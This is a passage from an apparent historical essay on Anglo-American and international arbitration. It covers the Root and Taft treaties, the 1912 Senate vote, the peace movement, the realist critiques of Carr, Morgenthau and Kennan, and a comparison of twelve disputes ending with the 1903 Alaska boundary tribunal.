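Roosevelt later accepted the Senate's terms. In 1908 and 1909 his last secretaries of state, chiefly Elihu Root, concluded new treaties on that basis, and the United States ratified 22 of them. The partners included Britain, France, Italy, Austria-Hungary and Japan, but not Russia or Germany, although Germany had signed one of Hay's treaties.

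The Root treaties had some practical value. In 1909 the Senate approved the compromis for the North Atlantic fisheries case under the treaty with Britain. But the same treaty did not lead to arbitration over the Panama Canal. In 1912 Congress exempted American coastal shipping from the canal's tolls, and Britain objected that this violated a treaty of 1901. The Root treaty covered disputes like this one, about the meaning of a treaty, unless a vital interest was at stake. Noyes notes that even Taft wavered over whether to arbitrate. Congress ended the dispute by repealing the exemption in 1914.

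### Taft's test for a justiciable dispute

Taft had been a judge, and he trusted courts more than most presidents did. In a speech in March 1910, he proposed arbitration treaties without the vital-interests exception. The United States signed two such treaties, with Britain and France, on August 3, 1911. Taft hoped that other countries would follow and that a permanent world court would eventually replace the treaties.

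The text of the British treaty, in the U.S. Senate's *Arbitration with Great Britain* (1911), begins by observing that the two countries had no important disputes outstanding. Article I then set out two conditions for arbitration:

- one government had to be making a "claim of right" against the other, under a treaty or otherwise;
- the dispute had to be justiciable, which the treaty defined as "susceptible of decision by the application of the principles of law or equity".

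The old exception depended on how much a dispute mattered to a government, but that was irrelevant under Taft's test. The *Alabama* claims, for example, had touched British honour, but they would have qualified for arbitration because there were agreed rules for deciding them. If the United States had demanded Canada only because it wanted the territory, the dispute would not have qualified, since a tribunal would have had no claim of right to judge.

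A supporter's article from the time, reprinted in *A Legal Framework for World Peace* (2014), gives examples of justiciable subjects, including boundaries, fishing rights, the use of water power, structures built on frontiers and attacks on foreigners. The writer argued that questions of "governmental or traditional policy" were by nature outside the treaties.

Opponents complained that the definition was too vague. They particularly disliked the word "equity", because France lacked the separate system of equity that English and American courts had developed. Taft answered that equity here meant softening the law where applying it strictly would be unjust, and that many earlier arbitrators had worked under similar instructions. He also pointed to the US Supreme Court, which had long decided which disputes between American states it could hear.

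The comparison with the Supreme Court was only partly convincing. The American states had accepted a common constitution and a permanent court with a large body of earlier decisions, while Britain and the United States would have had to rely on new commissioners for each dispute. Taft was not entirely consistent about which politically sensitive disputes would pass his test, but he was clear that a country's right to preserve itself was not justiciable.

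### Who would apply the test?

A clause in Article III of the treaties took this decision away from the two governments. If they disagreed about whether a dispute was justiciable, they had to send the question to a Joint High Commission of Inquiry, to which each would normally name three of its own citizens. If at least five of the six members found that the dispute fell within Article I, the governments had to arbitrate it.

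The clause was less dangerous to the United States than its opponents implied. Three of the commissioners were American, and at least two of them had to agree that a dispute was arbitrable for the commission to reach the required five votes. Taft had first wanted the arbitrators to decide whether a dispute was arbitrable, but he chose the commission because he thought the Senate would accept it more readily.

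The commission could also investigate any other dispute, justiciable or not, at either government's request. Its findings and recommendations would bind neither government, and either could delay the inquiry for a year to allow for diplomacy. William Jennings Bryan later based his own treaties on this kind of non-binding inquiry.

Taft illustrated the procedure with an imaginary British violation of the Monroe Doctrine. Even if the American public was as angry as it had been before the war with Spain in 1898, and the government was sure the matter was not arbitrable, the United States would have to ask Britain to name its three commissioners. Taft meant this as an argument for the treaties, because the procedure would slow a rush to war. A senator who thought foreigners should have no say about the Monroe Doctrine could easily have taken it as an argument against the treaties.

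The treaties still required a special agreement for each case, with the Senate's consent. They did not make clear what would happen if the commission found a dispute arbitrable and the Senate then refused. Secretary of State Philander Knox said that the Senate's powers would remain "unimpaired", which would have made the commission's decision much less binding than it looked. Many senators concluded that they would have to approve the arbitration and could argue only about its details. On that reading, the treaties asked them to give up the power they had won from Roosevelt.

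### The fight over ratification

In August 1911, little more than a week after the treaties were signed, the Senate foreign relations committee recommended deleting the commission's power to decide which disputes could be arbitrated. The Star (Christchurch)'s *Arbitration* (1911) reported that senators feared "Old World dominance". It also reported that the Senate had already amended the treaties, but the full Senate did not vote until March 1912.

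Opponents argued that the Constitution did not allow the Senate to delegate its treaty powers to an international commission. Taft replied that the United States had taken part in dozens of arbitrations without anyone calling them a delegation of power, and that agreeing in advance to arbitrate a defined class of disputes was no different in principle. He added that the Senate had already approved the convention for the International Prize Court, which would have ruled on its own jurisdiction.

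Noyes finds Taft's answer persuasive, and it is hard to disagree. He suggests that senators made the constitutional argument mainly because they believed they *should* have a say in each case, whatever the Constitution required.

Other objections were about the results of arbitration. Some opponents expected more complaints against the United States than by it, and doubted that foreign arbitrators would be impartial or have clear enough law to apply. Roosevelt, who had left office, campaigned against the treaties on the principle of "righteousness over peace". He and Mahan, by then an admiral, argued that the country should uphold its power and prestige even where there were legal objections.

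Roosevelt's position had changed less than it might seem. In 1905 he had complained that the Senate was making a modest arbitration promise worthless, but that promise exempted disputes over honour and vital interests. Taft's treaties would have required the country to arbitrate those disputes too.

Taft toured the country to defend the treaties, which were popular. He admitted that the United States would lose some cases, perhaps important ones, and said nobody could make an omelet "without breaking eggs". He thought losing a case was better than fighting a war or paying for an endless arms race.

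The Senate voted in March 1912.

| Question | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the commission's power to decide what was arbitrable | 42 | 40 |
| Exempt certain subjects | 46 | 36 |
| Approve the amended treaties | 76 | 3 |

The exempted subjects were:

- the Monroe Doctrine and "other purely governmental policy";
- the admission of foreigners to the United States or to its states' schools;
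- the debts of American states;
- the territorial integrity of the United States.

Taft refused to ratify the amended treaties, saying that "their own father could not recognize" them. He planned to submit the originals again after the 1912 elections had replaced some of the senators, but he lost the presidency in those elections.

### Which explanation fits the votes?

Of the explanations for why the Senate blocked general treaties, the defense of its own powers has the longest record behind it. Senators demanded a say over arbitrators in 1897, insisted on approving every case in 1905, and removed the commission's power in 1912. When they kept control over individual cases, they approved 22 treaties in 1908–1909 and the two amended treaties in 1912. But the vote to remove the commission's power passed by two votes, so nearly half of the senators voting were willing to accept the commission.

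The Senate voted to exempt certain subjects by a larger margin than it voted to remove the commission's power. Removing that power already allowed the Senate to refuse any case about the Monroe Doctrine, so the vote to list exemptions as well suggests that many senators cared about the subjects themselves, and not only about who decided which disputes went to arbitration. The American delegation at The Hague had made a similar reservation about the doctrine in 1899. However, the senators voted on all the exemptions together in 1912, so the total does not show how many would have supported each one.

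**Immigration and state debts.** The exemption for schools makes little sense for treaties with Britain and France alone, but senators may have been thinking of Japan, which Taft's supporters often mentioned as a future treaty partner. Japan had protested in 1906 when San Francisco ordered Japanese children into a separate school. The exemption for debts protected southern states that owed money on old bonds, though Noyes doubts that the states needed it, because the treaties covered only disputes "hereafter arising". These concerns probably won some votes for the exemptions, but they had little to do with the commission or with the Senate's demands in 1905.

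**Irish-American and German-American opposition.** Members of both groups campaigned against Taft's treaties. Yet the Senate made the same changes to the French treaty as to the British one and approved both almost unanimously. Senators who mainly wanted to avoid an agreement with Britain would have been unlikely to vote for even a weakened one. This explanation fits 1897 better, when the Senate rejected the British treaty even after amending it.

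**Party politics.** Democrats did not want to give Taft, a Republican president, a success in an election year. *Emasculated by the Senate*, a newspaper report from March 1912, attributes the narrow defeat of the commission clause to Democratic votes. The final vote of 76 to 3 is not strong evidence against this, since a Democrat could support the weakened treaties and still deny Taft what he wanted. But Republicans, the party of Lodge and Roosevelt, had a majority in the Senate, and the clause would probably have survived if they had all supported it.

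Taft also consulted the Senate's leaders too little before signing the treaties. The commission lost by only two votes, so better preparation might have saved it. Noyes thinks the United States would probably have accepted treaties whose terms the Senate's leaders had agreed to beforehand. That is likely, but those terms might well have resembled the amended treaties that Taft refused to ratify.

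## What did the campaigners for arbitration promise, and were their realist critics right?

Campaigners promised that governments would fight less often if they agreed in peacetime on a fair judge for their disputes. Between the 1840s and 1914 they put arbitration on diplomatic agendas and got some of their ideas into treaties, but there is little evidence that they changed what any government did in a crisis. Realists later argued that courts could never have done much more, because power decides the most serious disputes between states. The realists were largely right about disputes in which one state wanted to change the existing order, but not every dangerous dispute was of that kind.

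### The theory

Henry Richard, a Welsh member of Parliament and secretary of the London Peace Society, explained the theory to the House of Commons in July 1873. According to Hansard, he said that nations, like individuals, often quarrel without bad intentions, because they misunderstand the facts or read their obligations differently. But nations had "no stated tribunal" to go to. Governments therefore expected force to decide their disputes, so they armed, and their neighbours armed in reply. He put the cost to Europe at £550 million a year, though nearly half of this was an estimate of what the soldiers would have produced in civilian work.

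The campaigners for arbitration proposed to provide the judge that nations lacked. Richard Cobden, who had led the campaign for free trade in Britain, thought that the judge's decisions would also become precedents. He expected these to form, over time, a common law among nations that governments could consult to settle many disputes.

Cobden admitted that nobody could enforce an award. He relied on disgrace instead, saying a government that broke its promise to arbitrate would go to war "with the brand of infamy stamped upon its banners". Yet in the same speech he blamed newspapers and popular excitement for making small disputes dangerous. He never explained why the public would be calm and fair once a tribunal had ruled against its own country.

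### From a congress of nations to a treaty clause

Religious pacifists, many of them Quakers, founded peace societies in New York and London just after the Napoleonic Wars. William Ladd, a former sea captain, brought several American groups together in 1828 as the American Peace Society. In 1840 the society published *Prize Essays on a Congress of Nations*, which contained five essays from a competition and a sixth in which Ladd combined the best ideas from the rejected entries. He proposed a congress of ambassadors to agree on international law and a separate court to apply it, with public opinion as the only means of enforcement.

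William Jay, a judge and the son of the man who negotiated the 1794 treaty, thought a congress of nations "utterly chimerical" for the time being. In *War and Peace* (1842), he recommended starting smaller, as British abolitionists had done when they attacked the slave trade before slavery. He wanted the United States to put a clause in its next treaty with France committing both countries not to fight over any future dispute, to submit it to one or more friendly powers, and to obey the award. He expected other countries to copy the clause until there were enough such treaties for the signatories to form a general court.

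Jay's clause had no exception for honour or vital interests, so it went further than most arbitration treaties that governments later signed. But it required a "special convention" for each dispute. A reluctant government could have avoided judgment by refusing to agree on the terms, as it could under the Anglo-French treaty of 1903.

### Two votes in the House of Commons

In June 1849, Cobden introduced a motion in Parliament, supported by nearly 200,000 petitioners, asking the government to propose arbitration treaties to other countries. The Spectator reported that the motion caused alarm because earlier campaigners had wanted general disarmament, a fixed tribunal and a new code of law, but that the alarm subsided once Cobden explained it. According to Hansard's *House of Commons*, he opposed an international army, which he feared would lead to more armed interference. He also preferred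 experts to monarchs as judges. For the Maine boundary, he suggested the best geographers from each country, with the explorer Alexander von Humboldt as umpire.

Lord John Russell, then prime minister, who would later refuse to arbitrate the *Alabama* claims in 1865, gave two examples of how arbitration could go wrong. When Louis XIV invaded the Dutch Republic in 1672, an arbitrator looking for a compromise might have given France land that the Dutch needed to defend themselves. If an arbitrator had told France to leave Algiers after its conquest of 1830, no French government could have obeyed, and Britain, which had quietly accepted the conquest, would then have felt bound to see the award respected.

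Cobden did not answer the Algiers example in his reply. It was a serious objection, because an award that the loser ignores can leave the winner with a worse grievance than before. The Commons rejected his motion by 176 votes to 79.

Richard did better in 1873, ten months after the Geneva tribunal had given the movement its best example. By his count, more than a million working men had petitioned in support. His motion asked the government to discuss with other powers how to improve international law and create "a general and permanent system of International Arbitration". William Gladstone, the prime minister, praised the aim but asked him to withdraw the motion. Other countries already suspected that the neutrality rules in the Treaty of Washington served British and American interests, and Gladstone feared that a grand British plan would look self-serving too.

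Richard insisted on a vote and won by 98 to 88, with Gladstone voting against him. (Hansard's summary line reverses the figures, but its lists of names show the correct ones.) In her reply, the Queen promised only to keep recommending arbitration on suitable occasions, and Gladstone's government proposed no general system.

### The lawyers break with the pacifists

The Geneva award also briefly brought lawyers and pacifists together. In 1873 each group founded its own organization, as Chen (2024) describes in *Deciphering l'esprit d'internationalité*. In September the Belgian lawyer Gustave Rolin-Jaequemyns gathered a few jurists in Ghent to form the Institute of International Law. The next month, two American pacifists, Elihu Burritt and James Miles, held a larger conference in Brussels, which created what is now the International Law Association.

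At Brussels the pacifists wanted a complete code of international law and arbitration of every dispute. The Swiss jurist Johann Kaspar Bluntschli answered that arbitration was not enough where a state's existence or vital interests were at stake. Montague Bernard, a British jurist, warned that states would immediately reject a plan without exceptions. The participants agreed on a resolution that described arbitration as "even obligatory on all nations", but they declined to say that it could work in every case.

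Chen argues that the lawyers stressed such differences partly to establish international law as a science and a profession of its own. That may be so, but their objection was still reasonable. Because they had raised it, much of the later realist criticism was already familiar within the movement.

The lawyers' most useful work was on procedure. The Institute of International Law's *Draft Regulations for International Arbitral Procedure*, adopted in August 1875, dealt with several problems that had spoiled earlier arbitrations:

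- a majority of all the arbitrators could decide even if others refused to take part, which would have stopped the American walkout of 1799 from halting the debts commission;
- arbitrators could settle doubts about their jurisdiction that came from the wording of the compromis, unless the parties had agreed otherwise;
- if neither side proved its claim, the tribunal normally had to state what the law actually was, which the Dutch king did not do in 1831;
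- awards had to give reasons unless the compromis said otherwise.

The rules could not help much if a government did not want a tribunal, because the agreement to arbitrate lapsed when either side refused to help form one. The Institute also made an award void for "essential error", which would have given almost any loser an argument for rejecting it.

### Parliamentarians, hotel guests and a steelmaker

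William Randal Cremer, a carpenter and trade unionist who became a member of Parliament, concentrated on getting politicians to work together across borders. In 1887 he helped organize an appeal for arbitration to the American president and Congress. According to Hansard, 234 members of the House of Commons signed it. Two years later he and the French economist Frédéric Passy founded the Inter-Parliamentary Union, an association of legislators from different countries.

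Bertha von Suttner, an Austrian baroness, reached a much larger audience with her anti-war novel *Lay Down Your Arms* (1889). She also founded the Austrian Peace Society. *War and International Adjudication* cites a historian's argument that the society promoted international courts at the expense of related policies because courts were a politically safe cause in Austria. They were probably a safe cause elsewhere too, since a government could praise arbitration without reducing its army.

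In 1895, Albert Smiley, a Quaker hotel owner, invited fifty prominent men to his resort at Lake Mohonk, New York. The meeting became an annual conference of about 300 guests and ran until 1916. Its stated purpose, according to the TriCollege Libraries' *Lake Mohonk Conference on International Arbitration Records*, was "creating and directing public sentiment" in favor of arbitration and an international court. Hucker's *Lake Mohonk Conferences on International Arbitration* finds that many of the guests also supported other reforms, from women's rights to vegetarianism. They had seen reform succeed at home and expected it to succeed abroad.

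The steelmaker Andrew Carnegie supplied most of the movement's money. In 1903 he gave $1.5 million to build the Peace Palace at The Hague for the Permanent Court of Arbitration, and it opened in August 1913. In 1910 he gave $10 million to set up the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. He told its trustees that once they had abolished war, they should choose the next worst evil to work on.

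Most campaigners expected arbitration to work among countries like their own. Jay hoped for an eventual union of "every Christian nation", and the Institute addressed its rules to "civilized peoples". When opponents joked that Cobden would have to sign treaties with pirates in Borneo, he answered that he would be satisfied to begin with France and the United States. Cobden criticized colonial wars, but many later supporters of arbitration were comfortable with empire. Their plans let governments arbitrate who owned a colony without giving its people any say. In the Savarkar case of 1911, for example, Britain and France argued over who should hold an Indian prisoner, and India was not a party.

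### What the campaign changed

The campaigners' influence is easiest to document in conference agendas and draft texts.

| What campaigners did | What governments did next |
|---|---|
| Lobbied the Congress of Paris in 1856 for an arbitration clause | Recorded a wish that states in a serious dispute would first turn to a friendly power |
| Adopted the Institute's rules in 1875 | Adopted Hague rules in 1899 that were similar on several points |
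| Presented an Inter-Parliamentary Union plan for a permanent court in 1895–1896 | Founded a permanent court in 1899, on a different plan |
| Asked President Theodore Roosevelt for a second Hague conference in September 1904 | Roosevelt proposed one the next month |
| Wrote a model treaty in 1906 with a list of subjects for compulsory arbitration | Portugal proposed a similar list at The Hague in 1907, but the conference did not adopt it |

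The request to Roosevelt is the clearest case, because he promised the conference to the Inter-Parliamentary Union's delegates in person. *NYSBA's Noblest Act* (Greenberg, 2023) describes how the New York State Bar Association also worked with two American presidents, in 1896 and 1899, on plans for a world court. In 1899 Secretary of State John Hay told the American delegation to propose such a court, according to American Foreign Relations.

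Similar wording does not prove that the campaigners caused the result, but some of them also took part in the conference. Tobias Asser and Friedrich Martens belonged to the Institute and then represented governments at The Hague. Édouard Descamps, the Belgian senator who had presented the Inter-Parliamentary Union's plan to governments, wrote the report of the conference's arbitration committee. Their influence probably came from knowing the subject better than the diplomats and having drafts ready when governments suddenly wanted them.

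Crises that the campaigners changed are much harder to find. In July 1870 the British government reminded France and Prussia of the wish recorded at Paris in 1856. They fought anyway, and Gladstone told Parliament in 1873 that the British effort had "entirely failed". The Hague rules did help Britain and Russia in the Dogger Bank crisis of 1904, and the campaigners may deserve some indirect credit for that. In July 1914, suggestions of going to The Hague had no effect.

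### The realist critique

Some of the criticism predated the war. In 1899 Captain Mahan, the American naval historian, warned that a promise to arbitrate could impair a nation's "moral freedom" to do what it thought right. The later critics were more concerned with power than with conscience.

E. H. Carr, a British historian and former diplomat, made the most influential realist argument in *The Twenty Years' Crisis* (1939). He held that law reflects the political order that produced it, so it tends to protect whoever did well out of that order. Within a country, a legislature can change the law when enough people object, but there was no legislature to change the law between states. He also thought the most serious disputes arise when a dissatisfied state wants to change its legal position, not when two states disagree about what that position is. In such a dispute, a court that applies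 the law has to rule against the dissatisfied state, which then has no peaceful way to get what it wants.

Carr concluded that change had to come through bargaining that took account of power. He was less convincing about what such bargaining should look like. In the first edition of his book, he called the talks that led to the Munich agreement of 1938 the nearest recent approach to peaceful change on a major issue. In that agreement, Britain and France let Germany take part of Czechoslovakia. Germany occupied most of the rest of the country within six months, and Carr removed the passage after the war.

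Hans Morgenthau, a German lawyer who became a leading American political scientist, distinguished disputes from tensions, an idea he developed from his doctoral thesis of 1929. A dispute contains a definite claim that a court can accept or reject. A tension is a conflict over the distribution of power, and the two sides may never put that conflict into words. Morgenthau pointed out that a small legal claim can stand for a large tension. Governments will then refuse to let a court decide the claim, because losing it would look like losing the larger contest.

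This theory explains why governments sometimes treat trivial matters as vital, but it is hard to use for prediction. In 1908, a dispute over six deserters at Casablanca seemed to stand for the whole Franco-German rivalry in Morocco, but it went to arbitration. The theory could never be wrong if every such case were reclassified afterwards as an ordinary dispute.

George Kennan, an American diplomat, applied similar ideas to his own country in *American Diplomacy* (1951). He thought American leaders had assumed that other nations shared their attachment to law, and that rules could therefore restrain dangerous governments. He named arbitration treaties and the Hague conferences as examples of this "legalistic-moralistic approach". He believed this approach distracted Americans from power and national interest, and made them treat opponents as criminals they had to defeat completely.

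Kennan was describing American speeches more than American commitments. Between 1897 and 1912 the Senate would not approve any general arbitration treaty unless the treaty left it control over individual cases. Whatever the faults of American policy in these years, the country had hardly bound itself to arbitrate.

### Lauterpacht's reply

In *The Function of Law in the International Community* (1933), Hersch Lauterpacht, an international lawyer who later sat on the International Court of Justice, denied that some disputes are by nature unsuitable for judges. If no rule of law supports a state's claim, he argued, the court can reject it, and the rejection is a legal answer even if the claimant dislikes it. The Institute's rules of 1875 had rested on the same idea, since they did not let a tribunal refuse judgment on the ground that the law was unclear.

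A dispute can therefore be important and still be legal. Lauterpacht argued that when a government calls a dispute political, it usually means only that it does not want a court to decide it. He accepted that states sometimes need new law, not just a ruling under the old law. But he thought that judges could soften unfair rules to some extent, and that governments could authorize a tribunal to go further and propose changes to the law.

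In his view, Taft's test for a justiciable dispute would have excluded very little, because a court could hear and dismiss a country's demand for Canada even if it had no legal basis. The realists would have replied that the country would still want Canada after the court dismissed its claim.

### One award and one crisis

The fur-seal award of 1893 gives some support to both sides. No settled rule said whether a country could own seals in the open ocean, but the arbitrators still found a legal answer, as Lauterpacht would have expected. The United States stopped relying on the claim, even though it was the dissatisfied party, and one cause of clashes at sea disappeared. That outcome is hard to explain if courts can do nothing about demands for new rights.

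Britain then used the award to defend the existing freedom to hunt at sea, which fits Carr's argument. The two governments had also tried something like Lauterpacht's remedy by authorizing the tribunal to write new rules, but the herd recovered only after the 1911 bargain.

The Bosnian crisis of 1908–1909 gives the realists a stronger case. Lauterpacht was right that a tribunal could have decided whether the annexation broke the Treaty of Berlin. But his argument depended on states consenting, and Austria-Hungary had no reason to consent.

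Even a ruling for the objectors would have settled little. It would have restored Turkey's formal title to provinces it had not governed for thirty years, but Austria-Hungary, Russia and Serbia would still have competed for influence in the Balkans. Still, Austria-Hungary wanted the other powers to accept the annexation formally, so it evidently thought the treaty had some value.

Lauterpacht and the realists were partly answering different questions. Lauterpacht showed that judges could decide almost any dispute, and the realists explained why governments would often not let them. Carr wrongly assumed that the disputes most likely to cause a war are always about changing the existing order. The firing at the Dogger Bank nearly caused a war, although neither side was asking for a new treaty or border.

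### What recent historians have revised

Maartje Abbenhuis shows in *The Hague Conferences and International Politics, 1898–1915* (2018) that people at the time took the Hague conferences seriously, though historians who know that a world war began in 1914 can easily dismiss them. Newspapers around the world followed the meetings closely, and governments were careful about how they appeared there. By 1914 "The Hague" had become common shorthand for international law. Her evidence makes the movement look less marginal than the realists suggested, although a government can care about its reputation and still go to war.

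In *Legalist Empire* (2016), Benjamin Coates challenges Kennan's contrast between law and power. He finds that the American lawyers who promoted international courts often also helped build and defend an American empire. They believed the United States was spreading order and civilization, and they used legal arguments to justify its interventions in Latin America.

Elihu Root is the best example. As secretary of war he oversaw American rule in the Philippines and helped draft the terms that gave the United States a right to intervene in Cuba. As secretary of state he negotiated most of the arbitration treaties of 1908–1909 and sponsored the Central American court. In 1910 he became the first president of Carnegie's peace endowment.

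## Which political conditions made great powers accept arbitration?

Great powers accepted arbitration mainly when losing the case would harm them much less than a war, and they usually limited in advance how much they could lose. They were also more willing when ministers needed someone else to take the blame for a concession. Friendship between the governments made agreement easier, but bitter rivals sometimes agreed to arbitrate too. The Anglo-American reconciliation after 1895, the most common explanation for why arbitration flourished, cannot explain earlier cases or those between other countries.

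### Twelve disputes compared

The table includes three refusals and two rejected awards because a list of successes alone could not show why arbitration succeeded. The same conditions may have existed in disputes that governments refused to arbitrate. The table also includes two disputes between Chile and Argentina, which were not great powers but came close to war. The entries are rough judgments, and those for the cost of war reflect what governments seem to have expected at the time.

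| Dispute | Stakes | Cost of war | Clarity of the law | Trusted third parties | Domestic pressure | Relations | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maine boundary, 1827–1832 | Thinly settled land | High | Low | Dutch king | Maine opposed concessions | Wary | US rejected award |
| *Alabama*, 1865 | Money, British honour | High | Low | None tried | Anger in US, pride in Britain | Hostile | Britain refused |
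| *Alabama*, 1871–1873 | Money, safety of British shipping | High, especially for Britain | High, after the parties agreed on rules | Three neutral members | Both governments needed cover | Tense | Britain obeyed |
| Fur seals, 1892–1893 | Hunting rights | High | High on ownership, low on hunting limits | Three neutral members | Canadian sealers | Strained | Both obeyed |
| Venezuelan boundary, 1895–1899 | Gold, settlers, Orinoco mouth | Very high for Britain | Low | Russian umpire | Strong in US | Tense, then better | Accepted until 1962 |
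| Andes boundary, 1902 | Land, naval balance | Ruinous | Low | Britain | Nationalists against, bankers for | Hostile | Both obeyed |
| Alaska boundary, 1903 | Route to goldfields | Very high for Britain | Fairly high | None | Strong in Canada | Good | Both obeyed |
| Dogger Bank, 1904–1905 | Honour, fleet's passage | Very high | High, but facts disputed | Three neutral admirals | British public anger | Hostile | Both accepted inquiry |
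| Casablanca, 1908–1909 | Honour | Very high | Low | Three neutral members | Strong on both sides | Hostile, then better | Both obeyed |
| Bosnia, 1908–1909 | Provinces, influence in the Balkans | High, especially for Russia | Fairly high | Available | Strong in Serbia and Russia | Hostile | Austria-Hungary refused |
| Serbia, July 1914 | Serbian independence, Austrian power | Very high, but Vienna took the risk | Mixed | Available | Strong on both sides | Hostile | Austria-Hungary refused |
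| Beagle Channel, 1971–1978 | Islands, the surrounding sea | High | Disputed | Five judges | Argentine nationalists | Tense | Argentina rejected award |

The two *Alabama* rows are the most useful comparison because they involve the same countries and the same complaint. By 1871 Britain had come to fear American raiders, the two countries had agreed on rules for the tribunal, and Britain had a way to express regret without admitting fault. These changes happened together, so it is hard to say which mattered most.

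War would have been costly in every case where governments accepted arbitration, but also in the cases where they refused it. The cost gave them a reason to avoid war but did not ensure that they would choose arbitration. The availability of neutral judges did not lead to arbitration in 1914 either, and the Alaska panel had no neutral judges.

The law was often unclear in the disputes that governments did arbitrate. *Bringing Law to the Table* (Huth, Croco and Appel 2013), which examines territorial settlements since 1945, helps explain why. It argues that law guides negotiations best when its principles are well established and one side has the stronger claim. Both governments can then guess how a judge would rule, so they may not need one. And if a government expects to lose and badly wants to win, clear law is a reason to stay out of court, as it probably was for Austria-Hungary over Bosnia.

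### Did Britain and the United States arbitrate because they were becoming friends?

Britain and the United States were on opposite sides in half of these disputes. Their relations improved greatly in the decade after President Cleveland's threat over Venezuela in December 1895. Britain stayed neutral but friendly when the United States fought Spain in 1898, and the American government did the same during Britain's war against the Boers in South Africa. In 1901 Britain gave up its treaty right to share control of a Central American canal. By 1906 it had withdrawn most of its warships from the Caribbean and its last garrisons from Canada.

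Canada's weakness is one possible reason Britain accepted arbitration with the United States. Around 1900, Canada had about 5 million people and the United States had 76 million. But Canada had been exposed for decades, and in 1861 Britain still sent about 11,000 soldiers there and demanded the release of two Confederate envoys whom an American warship had taken off a British steamer. By the 1890s, Britain was less confident that a war in North America was worth preparing for.

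Trade and lending gave Britain and the United States something to lose. Britain bought nearly half of American exports in the mid-1890s, and British investors were the largest foreign holders of American securities. Share prices in New York fell sharply after Cleveland's message, which strengthened the case for compromise. But an equally large trade had not kept Cleveland from sending the message.

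Pressure from other powers fits the timing better, although writers often exaggerate Germany's part in the first concession. In January 1896 the German emperor, William II, sent a telegram congratulating the president of the Transvaal, a Boer republic, on defeating a British raid. The telegram turned British anger from the United States to Germany. But Germany still had a small navy, and Britain was more worried about France and Russia, which had become allies. Germany began its large naval program in 1898, so German pressure better explains what Britain conceded after 1900.

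Many politicians also described the two peoples as one "Anglo-Saxon" race with the same political traditions. Arthur Balfour, then a cabinet minister, said in January 1896 that a war with the United States would have "some of the unnatural horror of a civil war". Such feelings were sincere, but common ancestry had not prevented war in 1812 or preparations for one in 1861. The idea became popular just as Britain needed American goodwill, so it may have done more to win support for the policy than to cause it.

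Political scientists combine these causes differently. Christopher Layne's *Kant or Cant* (1994) gives a realist account based on power. Stephen Rock's *Why Peace Breaks Out* (1989) compares pairs of great powers that reconciled with pairs that did not, and Charles Kupchan's *How Enemies Become Friends* (2010) follows reconciliation through several stages.

| Account | Why the two countries reconciled | Main difficulty |
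|---|---|---|
| Layne | Britain faced too many rivals and could not afford an American war | Does not by itself show why concessions led to lasting trust |
| Rock | They exercised power in different regions, had complementary economies and had similar societies | Several of these conditions existed before 1895 |
| Kupchan | Britain made a costly concession, each side then showed restraint, and trust and a shared identity followed | Britain made most of the large concessions |

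Rock counts complementary economies among the causes, while Kupchan thinks diplomacy has to come first and economic ties then deepen the friendship. The crisis of 1895 favors Kupchan, because extensive trade did not prevent it. Layne best explains why Britain did most of the conceding. But Britain had other rivals and could have tried as hard to satisfy Germany. Rock's point about geography helps explain why it did not. American power in the Caribbean threatened few vital British interests, whereas a large German fleet in the North Sea threatened Britain itself.

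Reconciliation between Britain and the United States cannot explain the Jay Treaty, the *Alabama* case or the fur-seal arbitration, because all three came before it. The success of the *Alabama* arbitration at Geneva in 1872 did not stop an American president from threatening war in 1895. Friendship did not produce a strong general treaty either, since the Senate weakened Taft's treaty with Britain in 1912, when relations were better than they had ever been.

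### The Alaska boundary tribunal

The Alaska dispute came in the middle of the reconciliation, so it is a good test of whether arbitration built the friendship. An 1825 treaty between Britain and Russia had given Russia a strip of the mainland coast, no more than ten marine leagues (about 35 miles) wide, which the United States bought with the rest of Alaska. The strip's width became important after gold was found in the Klondike in 1896. Many prospectors landed at the head of a long inlet called the Lynn Canal and walked over the mountains into Canada. The United States maintained that the strip ran around the heads of the inlets, which would leave Canada without a port on that route. Canada said the boundary crossed the inlets, leaving their upper ends in Canadian territory.

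The United States had the stronger case in the Alaska boundary dispute. Russia and then the United States had treated the whole coastal strip as theirs for decades, with little British protest, and British maps had shown the line much as the Americans did. Yet when Britain proposed arbitration on the Venezuelan model in 1899, the Americans wanted to keep their towns at the head of the Lynn Canal whatever the arbitrators decided, even though in 1895 they had demanded that Britain put its own settled districts in the Venezuelan dispute before a tribunal.

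The treaty of January 1903 instead created the six-member panel without an umpire, and called for "impartial jurists of repute". Roosevelt filled the American seats with his secretary of war, Elihu Root; Senator Henry Cabot Lodge, who had publicly dismissed the Canadian claim; and George Turner, a former senator from Washington state, whose merchants profited from the Klondike trade. None of the three was likely to vote for Canada, and the two Canadians on the British side were unlikely to vote against it, so only the vote of the English member, Lord Alverstone, was in doubt.

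Roosevelt backed the American case with pressure. He had quietly sent extra troops to southern Alaska in 1902. In July 1903 he wrote to Oliver Wendell Holmes, a Supreme Court justice who was visiting England, that if the panel deadlocked he would ask Congress for authority to mark the boundary where the United States claimed it, "without any further regard to the attitude of England and Canada". He said Holmes could privately tell this to Joseph Chamberlain, the British colonial secretary.

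On October 20, 1903, Alverstone and the three Americans ruled that the strip ran around the inlets, though the strip was narrower than the United States had claimed. They also divided four islands at the southern end, two for each country. The Canadian members refused to sign and were especially angry about the islands, because Alverstone had earlier drafted an opinion that gave Canada all four.

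Alverstone insisted that he had decided on the law and the evidence. This is believable for the inlets, where an honest neutral might well have voted the same way. It is harder to believe for the islands, because no principle obviously required an even split and his change of position looks like a concession to the Americans.

Posner and Yoo, in *A Theory of International Adjudication*, distinguish tribunals whose judges the parties appoint for one dispute from courts whose judges already hold fixed terms. Judges appointed for one dispute have a reason to please the parties, since otherwise nobody will use them again. The Alaska panel seems to support the idea that partisan judges can be useful, because the United States would not have accepted any other kind. But almost every tribunal before 1914 was appointed for one dispute, including those with neutral majorities, so the period offers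 little basis for comparing the two. The judges of the Central American court had fixed terms, and Nicaragua, under American protection, ignored two of the court's judgments.

The tribunal mostly reflected an existing friendship between Britain and the United States. Britain had conceded more over the canal two years earlier, and by 1903 it was not going to fight for the head of an inlet. Still, the panel helped the friendship somewhat. If Roosevelt had marked the line with soldiers, British ministers would have had to answer for it in public, and the Canadian government would have looked helpless. The panel let both governments lose the inlets without giving them up voluntarily. Many Canadians blamed Britain instead of the United States, and the verdict strengthened their demand for more control over their own foreign policy.

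### What the statistical studies found

Historians can always find a special reason why a state accepted arbitration in a particular case. Political scientists have tried to avoid this problem by comparing many disputes, nearly all of them over territory.

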